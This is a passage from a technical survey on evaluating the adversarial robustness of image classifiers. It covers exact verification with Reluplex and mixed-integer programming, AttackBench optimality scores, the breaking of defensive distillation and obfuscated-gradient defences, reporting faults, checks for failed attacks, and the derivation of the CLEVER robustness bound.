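| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the average of the improvements in individual cases, so it doesn't match the ratio of the two means. Apart from the row with only six finished searches, the attack distances were fairly close to the minimum on average. But in many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack distance, so the attack distance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum.

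Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to gradient descent, which had settled in a local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent found it. Moving the image randomly first did not help much, so restarting the attack from random points may not fix the problem.

If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for many of the others too. For a picture of a 9, on the adversarially trained network in l-infinity, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's. Trying every label and keeping the smallest distance does not remove this error, because if the exact distance is at least 21% shorter for every label, the smallest exact distance is also at least 21% shorter than the attack's smallest.

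### The searches that timed out

On the ordinary network, 52 of the 90 l-infinity searches ran out of time. The mean attack distance was 0.042 for the 38 that finished and 0.063 for all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. The 11.6% therefore describes cases where the boundary was unusually close, and the attack may have done better or worse on the rest.

Carlini and colleagues also reported a mean improvement of 6.0% across all 90 cases, using the shortest distance each search had found before time ran out. This is a lower bound, because a longer search might have found closer adversarial examples.

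Surprisingly, Reluplex finished far more often on the adversarially trained network, although the distances there were larger. Carlini and colleagues found no significant difference between the two networks in how many ReLUs switch on or off between an image and its adversarial example. A smaller number in the adversarially trained network could have explained the result.

The measured effect of adversarial training comes from only the 35 l-infinity cases that finished on both networks. The mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean attack distance rose by nearly the same factor, 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18, but only the exact distances rule out the possibility that training had just made adversarial examples harder for current attacks to find. This proof covers at most 10 images and one tiny network. In 7 of the 35 cases, training made the exact distance shorter,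 by 12.8% on average.

### Exact distances from mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found a much faster way to compute exact distances. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input x, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output y. The following constraints describe it exactly:

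y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the image that gives a wrong label the highest score.

Each variable a doubles the number of combinations that the solver might have to check. Tjeng and colleagues therefore began by bounding the input of every ReLU. A ReLU whose input can never change sign is either always zero or always equal to its input, so it needs no variable. On small MNIST networks, their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and every search finished, so the results were not limited to easy cases.

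These exact distances also showed how loose the lower bounds were. In l-infinity, the best certified lower bound was on average less than half the exact distance. A large gap between a certified bound and an attack distance therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack distance is far above the minimum.

Tjeng and colleagues also measured how much PGD overstates robust accuracy at a fixed radius. The table shows results for four MNIST networks with the same structure, each trained to resist l-infinity changes up to the radius given. For every image in the test set, the solver determined whether an adversarial example exists within the radius tested.

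| Radius | Robust accuracy measured by PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's estimate was nearly right at the smallest radius but almost 10 percentage points too high at the largest. PGD failed mostly on images whose exact distance was just below the radius. For these images, adversarial examples probably fill only a small part of the ball, and few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that many adversarial examples lie just inside the radius used for testing. The network would then look robust when tested with PGD at that radius. Measuring attack distances would probably reveal this, because an attack that can go slightly beyond the radius should find adversarial examples there.

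The solver's running time depends less on a network's size than on how many of its ReLUs can change sign. Tjeng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at a radius of 8/255, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. On average, fewer than 2,000 ReLUs could change sign, partly because the developers had trained the network to be provably robust. On an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, the solver failed to finish within 20 minutes on 16% of images.

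### A larger exact comparison

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) used Tjeng's solver to test seven attacks in l-infinity, one of which just added random noise. They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, and used about 2,250 images from each dataset. The table shows how much the mean attack distance exceeded the mean exact distance, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

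| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest result from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 31.8% |

Keeping the closest result for each image gave a much smaller error than any single attack. DeepFool was the most accurate attack on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST its error was about twice that of PGD. The Brendel-Bethge attack performed very poorly on CIFAR-10, but removing it raised the combined error on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. Using a variety of attacks mattered more than extra computation. With settings that required less computation, about eight hours on a desktop computer, the combined errors were 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

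The combined attack was less accurate on adversarially trained networks. Marro and Lombardi trained each of their six network designs with and without adversarial training, and the error was larger with it for all six. It rose from 4.5% to 8.8% for one MNIST design and from 1.6% to 4.4% for one CIFAR-10 design. Attack distances would therefore slightly exaggerate how much robustness the training added. Carlini and colleagues had found no such difference between their two networks, but they had far fewer cases.

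The errors were also regular. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances on average. Marro and Lombardi suggested using such lines to correct attack distances. They fitted lines intended to exceed the exact distance on only 1% of images, and on images not used for fitting, the lines exceeded it 0.9% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the network. But fitting a network's line requires exact distances for that network, so the method can't be used on networks too large to solve exactly.

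This comparison has a selection problem too. Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the solver had not found the exact distance within its time limit of up to two hours. This excluded 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases on average, and 44% on one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The networks were also poor classifiers by current standards, with at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

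Exact methods are unlikely to avoid such limits altogether. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Solvers have improved, but *FocusBranch* (2026) still reports timeouts for its exact method, which handles changes to a few pixels. The method settled 99.8% of cases with three changed pixels and 86.6% with five.

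### AttackBench and its optimality score

Evaluators have no exact distances to check attacks against for the large networks on leaderboards, so in AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared attacks with each other. They ran 102 implementations, from six public code libraries and the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

Each attack had a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AttackBench counts the passes and, once an attack has used them all, returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can make no more progress. It also keeps the closest adversarial example found during the run, because some attack implementations return the last one instead. Attacks that work at a fixed perturbation radius must divide their passes among ten runs at different radii.

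Cinà and colleagues criticized the usual measures, the median distance and the success rate at one radius, for three reasons. Researchers usually report the median for minimum-norm attacks and the success rate for fixed-budget attacks, so readers can't compare the two kinds directly. Neither measure shows whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger radii, which matters because an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image is probably faulty. Neither shows how far the attack is from the best possible result.

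Their alternative, the optimality score, uses the whole robustness curve. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and they draw a reference curve from these distances. An attack's score on one model is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the mean over all the models for a dataset.

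Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest distances that any attack found are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then ε₀ is 0.8 and A* is 0.5, the mean of the four. One of these attacks finds 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Its last distance counts as 0.8, so A is 0.55 and the score is (0.8 − 0.55)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 83%.

The score cannot be converted into a percentage error in distance. If the fourth image were much more robust, with a smallest distance of 3.2 and an attack distance of 3.4, the attack's errors would stay the same size, but its score would rise to 98%. A single very robust image can therefore make every attack look close to optimal.

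A more basic limitation is that the reference is only the best result found so far. If an image has an adversarial example at 0.1 and no attack gets closer than 0.2, an attack that finds 0.2 still gets the top score. This could easily happen, since most of the attacks follow the same gradients and may get stuck in the same places. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the reference curve the best-known lower bound on robustness. It is the lowest curve that the attacks reached, but each distance used to build it is still an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. They designed their online leaderboard to add new attacks without rerunning the old ones. A new attack that finds smaller distances changes the reference, so an older attack's score can fall even though its results are the same.

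### Scores in the l2 norm

The table gives overall l2 scores for CIFAR-10. AdvLib, Foolbox and ART are three of the code libraries. The figure for FMN in Foolbox is the mean of its published scores on the five models.

| Attack | Code | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | AdvLib and Foolbox | 92.9% |
| APGD | Original authors | 92.9% |
| FMN | AdvLib | 90.8% |
| FMN | Foolbox | 53.9% |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 40.6% |
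| DeepFool | ART | 32.3% |

DeepFool scores low partly because it stops at the first label change. On the undefended model, the Foolbox version used only about 160 of its 2,000 passes. It scored 67.2% there, but 0.9% on a model with gradient masking. FAB scored 97.4% on one adversarially trained model and 1.2% on the model with gradient masking. An average over five models can hide such a failure on one of them.

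These results also show that an attack's accuracy on a tiny network is a poor guide to its rank on a large one. DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks, only 6.1% above the exact distance. In AttackBench, which uses a different measure, its Foolbox version scored 46.8% in the same norm, one of the lowest results.

### The same attack in different libraries

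Some of the largest differences in AttackBench were between two versions of the same attack. In l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with ART's. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points at each radius, which is five in ART's version and one in the original. The extra starts used up the budget at large radii, before the attack had tried smaller ones. ART's version might do much better with more passes, so the low score reflects a bad match between the default and the budget more than a flaw in the method.

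The original code can be the worse choice. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's default loss was based on the differences between class scores. A report that a model withstood "APGD" is incomplete without the loss, which can matter more than the choice of attack.

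Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any of its starting images is not misclassified. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can fail with an indexing error when it processes images in batches, and Foolbox's l0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step. Crashes are easy to notice, but an implementation that runs normally and returns distances that are too large is more dangerous, because the evaluator may conclude that the model is robust.

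Some of AttackBench's figures also seem inconsistent. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, TorchAttacks' implementation of l2 APGD succeeded on only 5.2% of images, but its published score is 66.2%. Under the scoring formula, an attack with so few successes would normally score close to zero.

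## How have attack distances made weak defences look strong?

Attack distances that are too large are a particular problem in tests of new defences, because a defence may stop the attack from finding a nearby adversarial example while leaving the minimal adversarial distance almost unchanged. The best-known case is defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this method to make networks less sensitive to small changes. It relies on the softmax function, which turns a network's class scores z into probabilities:

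probability of class i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

T is called the temperature, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training picture, for example 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, at the same temperature.
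4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested the second network with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). This l0 attack uses gradients to choose a few features, sets them to an extreme value, and fails if changing 112 of them is not enough. On MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

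They also reported distance as the average minimum number of features the attack had to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% of the features to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%.

The MNIST average seems to consist mostly of failed attempts that ran up to the attack's limit of 112 pixels. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so the average rose from about 12 pixels to 108, just below that limit. In a test on 100 pictures at the same temperature, only about 12 of 900 attempts succeeded, so the attack found no adversarial example for at least 88 of the pictures.

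Papernot and colleagues also took the network's small gradients as evidence that distillation had made it smoother. After distillation at T = 100, the mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 without distillation. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the method also resisted the fast gradient sign attack.

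### How saturated outputs hid the gradient

The tiny gradients came instead from very large scores. During training at T = 100, the softmax function divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. At T = 1, the function no longer shrinks them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the total size of the scores averaged 482 with distillation and 5.8 without.

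Multiplying the scores in the cat-and-dog example by 100 does not move the boundary. The margin rises from 1.4 to 140 and its gradient from (3, 4) to (300, 400), so the l2 distance to the boundary is still 140/500 = 0.28. But the probability of "dog" drops from 20% to about 10⁻⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so the computer rounds the probability and its gradient to zero. An attack that follows the probability's gradient then has no direction to move in.

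Papernot and colleagues used a version of JSMA that relies on the probabilities. Another version uses the scores, which avoids the zero gradients but fails for a different reason. It treats all changes in the scores as equally important, and this flaw gets worse as the scores get larger. For example, it does not change a pixel that would raise the target's score by 10 if the change would also raise the score of a class with almost no chance of being predicted by 15.

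Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the scores by T before the softmax and making two smaller changes. At T = 100, the new version made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of the pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They acknowledged that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

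Carlini and Wagner's three later attacks, which use the scores in the penalty, succeeded on every picture. The table gives the mean distances they found when they tried every wrong class and kept the result for the easiest one.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| l2 | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
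| l-infinity | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.002 |

The last figure is probably a misprint, because the mean rose from 0.013 to 0.023 for randomly chosen target classes. On MNIST, the l0 distance increased by 18%, far less than the 790% in the original paper. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the l2 distance doubled but remained very small.

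They also repeated the experiment at different temperatures. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. With their own l2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was only −0.05, so raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and when that confidence was high enough, all of the examples fooled the distilled network too. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that Papernot and his co-authors later extended their method to address the numerical problems.

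A modern attack can still fail on a distilled network if it uses an unsuitable loss. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked one with APGD. They measured a robust accuracy of 99% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, which uses the probabilities, and 0% when it used a loss based on differences between the scores.

### A wrong verdict on retraining

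A weak attack can also mislead researchers about whether a training method works. The fast gradient sign method did this when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network. They divided each attack's distances by the same attack's distance for the original network, so the fast gradient sign method's larger perturbations alone do not explain why its results disagreed with DeepFool's.

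In a related experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained copies of the same network for five extra passes through the data, using examples from either DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method. Training on DeepFool's examples raised robustness by about 40% and lowered the error on ordinary pictures from 11.5% to 11.2%. Training on fast gradient sign examples raised that error to 21.2%, and it reduced the robustness of some of the other networks. The researchers suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. When they doubled or tripled the size of DeepFool's perturbations, training on them also became less effective.

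The 40% gain is also questionable because DeepFool both generated the training examples and measured the robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overstate robustness, since the network may learn to resist only that attack. This may be why the network trained on fast gradient sign examples looked so robust when tested with the same method.

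### Obfuscated gradients in published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. One conference is a small sample, and one of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defence.

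Obfuscated gradients arise in three ways. Some defences contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others act randomly, so the gradient differs each time an attacker computes it. Still others run the input through a long loop of calculations, which can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

Suppose that the cat-and-dog classifier rounds each feature to the nearest tenth before computing the scores. A tiny change to the input (0.5, 0.5) now has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack doesn't move the input. The evaluator records an infinite distance. But lowering both features by slightly more than 0.25 makes them round to 0.2, which changes the label to "dog". Rounding has increased the minimal l-infinity distance only from 0.2 to 0.25.

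Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which solves this problem. The attack computes the scores with the real rounding step but uses a smooth stand-in for that step when computing the gradient. Here the stand-in can leave the features unchanged, which restores the gradient of (3, 4), so the attack can lower both features until the label changes. For random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. For long loops, they used BPDA or rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

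One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use examples from another model, so the direct attack was clearly not the strongest available.

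The problem persisted after 2018. In 2024, an evaluation of a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found gradient masking there too.

### Three reporting faults

Even a sound attack can give a misleading number if the evaluator summarises its results badly, for example by averaging only over the pictures where it succeeds. Suppose five pictures have minimal adversarial distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.5. An attack that succeeds only on the first three gives a mean of 0.2. If masking makes the attack fail on those three and succeed on the other two, the mean is 0.95, almost twice the true value. Counting failures as infinite gives a median of 0.3 in the first case and infinity in the second, which at least shows that the attack failed on most of the pictures.

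Carlini and Wagner's own tables give the mean distance over successful attacks only, but they list the success rate beside each mean. For randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet, for example, the fast gradient sign method has a mean l-infinity distance of 0.064 and a success rate of 2%.

Another mistake is to compare two models in a norm that suits only one of them. For example, suppose two linear classifiers both have a margin of 1. Classifier A depends on one feature, with a gradient of 2. Classifier B depends on 100 features, with a gradient of 0.1 for each.

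| Classifier | l-infinity distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/1 = 1.0 |

A is five times as robust as B in l-infinity, but B is twice as robust as A in l2. If developers trained A to resist l-infinity changes, comparing the two only in l2 would make A look like a failure, while comparing them only in l-infinity would hide that A is weaker than B in l2. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training in l-infinity gives only limited robustness in other norms. They tested each defence in the norm and at the radius its developers had chosen, so that nobody could dismiss a successful attack as outside the original claim.

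The third fault is in the attack's code. Suppose a minimum-norm attack tries changes of size 0.50, 0.42, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.40, in that order, and only those of size 0.50, 0.42 and 0.41 change the label. The attack distance should be 0.41. If the code keeps only the last change, it returns the one of size 0.40, which does not change the label, and the evaluator records a failure.

Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries and in the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's loss very noisy. When they reproduced that evaluation, robust accuracy was 67%, but the attack had found and then discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the pictures. Keeping those examples would have lowered the figure to about 44%. They also averaged the gradient over random changes and ran the attack for longer, which lowered it to 9%.

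### Checks for failed attacks

The simplest check is to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each picture. Suppose that, on four pictures, one attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and another finds 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Each attack has a median of 0.55, but the smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with a median of 0.25.

This check can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. For example, ten gradient attacks will all fail on a defence that rounds its inputs. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" therefore recommends including attacks that don't use gradients. These attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, so if they do better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. However, randomised defences can make gradient-free attacks fail too.

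A more demanding check is to design an attack for the specific defence. One defence was based on JPEG compression. Its developers could not compute gradients through the compression, so they ran DeepFool on the network without it and tested whether the resulting images also fooled the full system. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its examples often fail on even a slightly different model. Pintor and colleagues reproduced this evaluation and found a robust accuracy of 74%, which fell to about 1% when they used BPDA and an attack that aimed for confident misclassification.

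The outcome of an adapted attack depends on its designer's skill and persistence, so a failed attack may only mean that a better one exists. Knowing the guidelines is also not enough; Pintor and colleagues point out that 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines again proved less robust than claimed.

Evaluators can also test an attack with no limit on the perturbation. The attack should then succeed on every picture, because it could turn the picture into a real member of another class. But an attack that passes this test may still need far too large a change. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" reports that the median l2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar picture with a different label is less than 9, which gives a ceiling for the median distance an attack should find. DeepFool's median of 9.0 on Madry's network was therefore implausible.

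The unlimited test also misses many cases of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) identified six CIFAR-10 networks with masked gradients, mainly from large gaps between the results of different attacks. Unlimited PGD fooled five of them on every picture, and the sixth kept only 4% accuracy.

The result of the test also depends on the attack. Pintor and colleagues found that APGD without a limit failed on three or four of ten pictures for a well-known adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues. Unlimited PGD succeeded on every picture when Gomes tested a network from the same work. A failure is a reason to fix the attack, but it does not prove that the network masks its gradients.

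Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested remedy.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more at random points very close to the input | Average the gradient over random changes |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Keep the best result |
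| The best loss was still clearly improving in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The example fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Adapt the attack to the whole defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

In one case, the fourth indicator showed that a test with 10 steps of PGD had stopped too early. With 100 steps, the robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. But Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose evaluations were already known to be wrong, so their results don't show how often the indicators would catch a new kind of fault. They also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered. A person still has to design the last two remedies.

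*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) instead proposes testing the attack on a modified version of the defended model. Adversarial examples are certain to exist in this version, so a sound attack should find nearly all of them. The test would have flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 defences. It wrongly passed the other two evaluations, which contained bugs. One bug was that the attack tried to move inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. The test can also fail an attack that is good enough to break a defence, as it did with improved attacks on four of the defences.

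### Measuring gradient masking directly

All of these checks look for signs that an attack has failed. Gomes instead tried to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients, using 25 CIFAR-10 networks, 22 of them with some form of defence. One of the two most successful measures is the cosine similarity between a single gradient step and the perturbation that PGD finds after ten steps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The other measure tracks how much PGD changes direction between steps.

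| Network | Accuracy under a single step | Accuracy under PGD | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 35% | 29.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on large single-step examples | 77% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary training | 43% | 0% | 0.06 |

The accuracies and similarities are for an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The network trained on large single-step examples appears very robust to a single-step attack, but its initial gradient points in almost the wrong direction, and PGD fools it every time. PGD is also too weak against Feature Scatter. AutoAttack lowers Feature Scatter's accuracy to 39%, and the defence's cosine similarity is well below the 0.65 to 0.77 of the published defences that show no signs of gradient masking.

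But a low similarity does not prove masking. The ordinary network in the table scores as low as the worst masked one, although it has no defence and PGD breaks it easily. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs a reliable robust network of the same design to compare against. A measure based on DeepFool performed worst, possibly because DeepFool works better on some networks than on others.

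The two better measures depend on PGD in a similar way. If the gradient is exactly zero, as it was for many pictures on the distilled networks, the single step and PGD give no directions to compare.

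## Why was CLEVER proposed, and how is it computed?

Every attack distance depends partly on the strength of the attack, so Weng and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that needs no attack. They modeled it on BLEU, which scores machine translations, and the Inception score, which scores generated images. Both rate the output without regard to the system that produced it.

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses the network's gradients at random points around the input to estimate a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance.

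Exact verification doesn't depend on an attack either, but it was far too slow for large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, note that verifying a single input could take a few hours on a network with only a few hundred neurons. Even useful lower bounds were available only for MNIST and CIFAR networks. Chen (2018), in *How CLEVER is your neural network*, a talk by one of CLEVER's developers, places the score between attacks and verification, since it uses theory from verification but requires little enough computation for large networks. Chen mainly suggested using it to compare a model before and after a modification, on the same inputs.

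### Earlier bounds based on rates of change

If a margin is 2 and cannot fall by more than 4 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 to change the label. A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which it can change, so an upper bound on this constant gives a lower bound on this distance.

Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013, computed a Lipschitz constant for each layer of a neural network and multiplied the results. The product is an upper bound on the whole network's constant, but usually a very loose one. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together the layers leave both features unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer's constant is 10, so the product is 100, and a distance bound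 based on it is 100 times too small. More layers can widen the gap.

The product also has to hold for every possible input. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) pointed out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions and steep only in the narrow zones between classes. Those zones determine the global constant, even for an input far from any of them. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore used the local Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate of change within a given radius of the input.

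Hein and Andriushchenko also bounded the margin directly instead of bounding each class score separately. If the gradient of the cat score is (3, 4) and that of the dog score is (3, 3), the gradient of the margin is (0, 1), with length 1. Adding the lengths of the two separate gradients gives 9.2, because the sum doesn't account for the scores mostly rising and falling together. They call the constant of the margin the cross-Lipschitz constant, which gives CLEVER its first letter. In their experiments, the local cross-Lipschitz limits were up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants.

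For a linear classifier, their bound equals the exact distance. For a neural network, they needed a formula that limits the gradient everywhere in the ball, and they derived one only for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function. In principle the same technique works for deeper networks, but it has to consider almost every path through the network, so the computation grows rapidly. Weng and colleagues kept the bound but replaced the formula with random sampling. Sampling works for a network of any depth, but it gives an estimate rather than a proven bound.

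### The bound and its proof

Let g be the margin of the predicted class over one rival, x0 the input and R the radius of a ball around it. L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest value of ‖∇g(x)‖_q at any point x in that ball, where ∇g is the gradient of g and q is the dual of p. Now take any change δ with a size of at most R. By the mean value theorem, there is a point on the straight line from x0 to x0 + δ where the gradient accounts for the whole change in the margin:

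g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ∇g(x0 + sδ)·δ, for some s between 0 and 1.

By Hölder's inequality, which also gave the distance formula for linear classifiers, the last term can't be lower than −‖∇g(x0 + sδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The gradient's norm is at most L anywhere in the ball, so

g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than g(x0)/L, so no change smaller than min(g(x0)/L, R) can put the rival ahead. The bound is capped at R because L limits how fast the margin can change only inside the ball, and the margin could fall much faster outside it.

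R can be too small or too large. For the one-feature classifier with margin g(x) = x² − 1, the margin at x = 3 is 8 and the minimal adversarial distance is 2. The slope of g is 2x, so the steepest slope within R of x = 3 is 2(3 + R).

| R | L | Margin divided by L | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A small R caps the bound, while a large R includes steep regions that are irrelevant to the nearest boundary. The best bound, at R = 1, is only half the true distance. The steepest slope in that ball is at x = 4, on the side away from the boundary, while the slope decreases toward the boundary. Under Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, the evaluator can choose the R that gives the largest bound, whereas CLEVER uses a single R.

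With more than one rival class, the evaluator computes a bound for each rival from that rival's margin and L, then takes the smallest. As with linear classifiers, the smallest bound may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Weng and colleagues call the bound for one chosen rival "targeted" and the smallest bound over all rivals "untargeted".

Most modern networks use ReLUs, which complicate the proof. A ReLU has a kink where its input crosses zero, so the margin has no gradient there and the mean value theorem doesn't apply to the whole line. But the margin's slope changes at only finitely many kinks along a straight line, so Weng and colleagues apply the theorem to each stretch between kinks and add up the results. If a line of length 1 has kinks at 0.3 and 0.8, the margin can change by at most 0.3L + 0.5L + 0.2L = L. The bound therefore still holds, provided that L is the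 steepest one-sided slope in any direction within the ball.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* adds a second version of the bound for networks that can be differentiated twice, which excludes ReLU networks. It uses the slope at the input itself, m, and the greatest curvature in the ball, h. A change of size r then leaves a margin of at least g(x0) − m·r − ½h·r², which reaches zero at

r = (−m + √(m² + 2h·g(x0))) / h.

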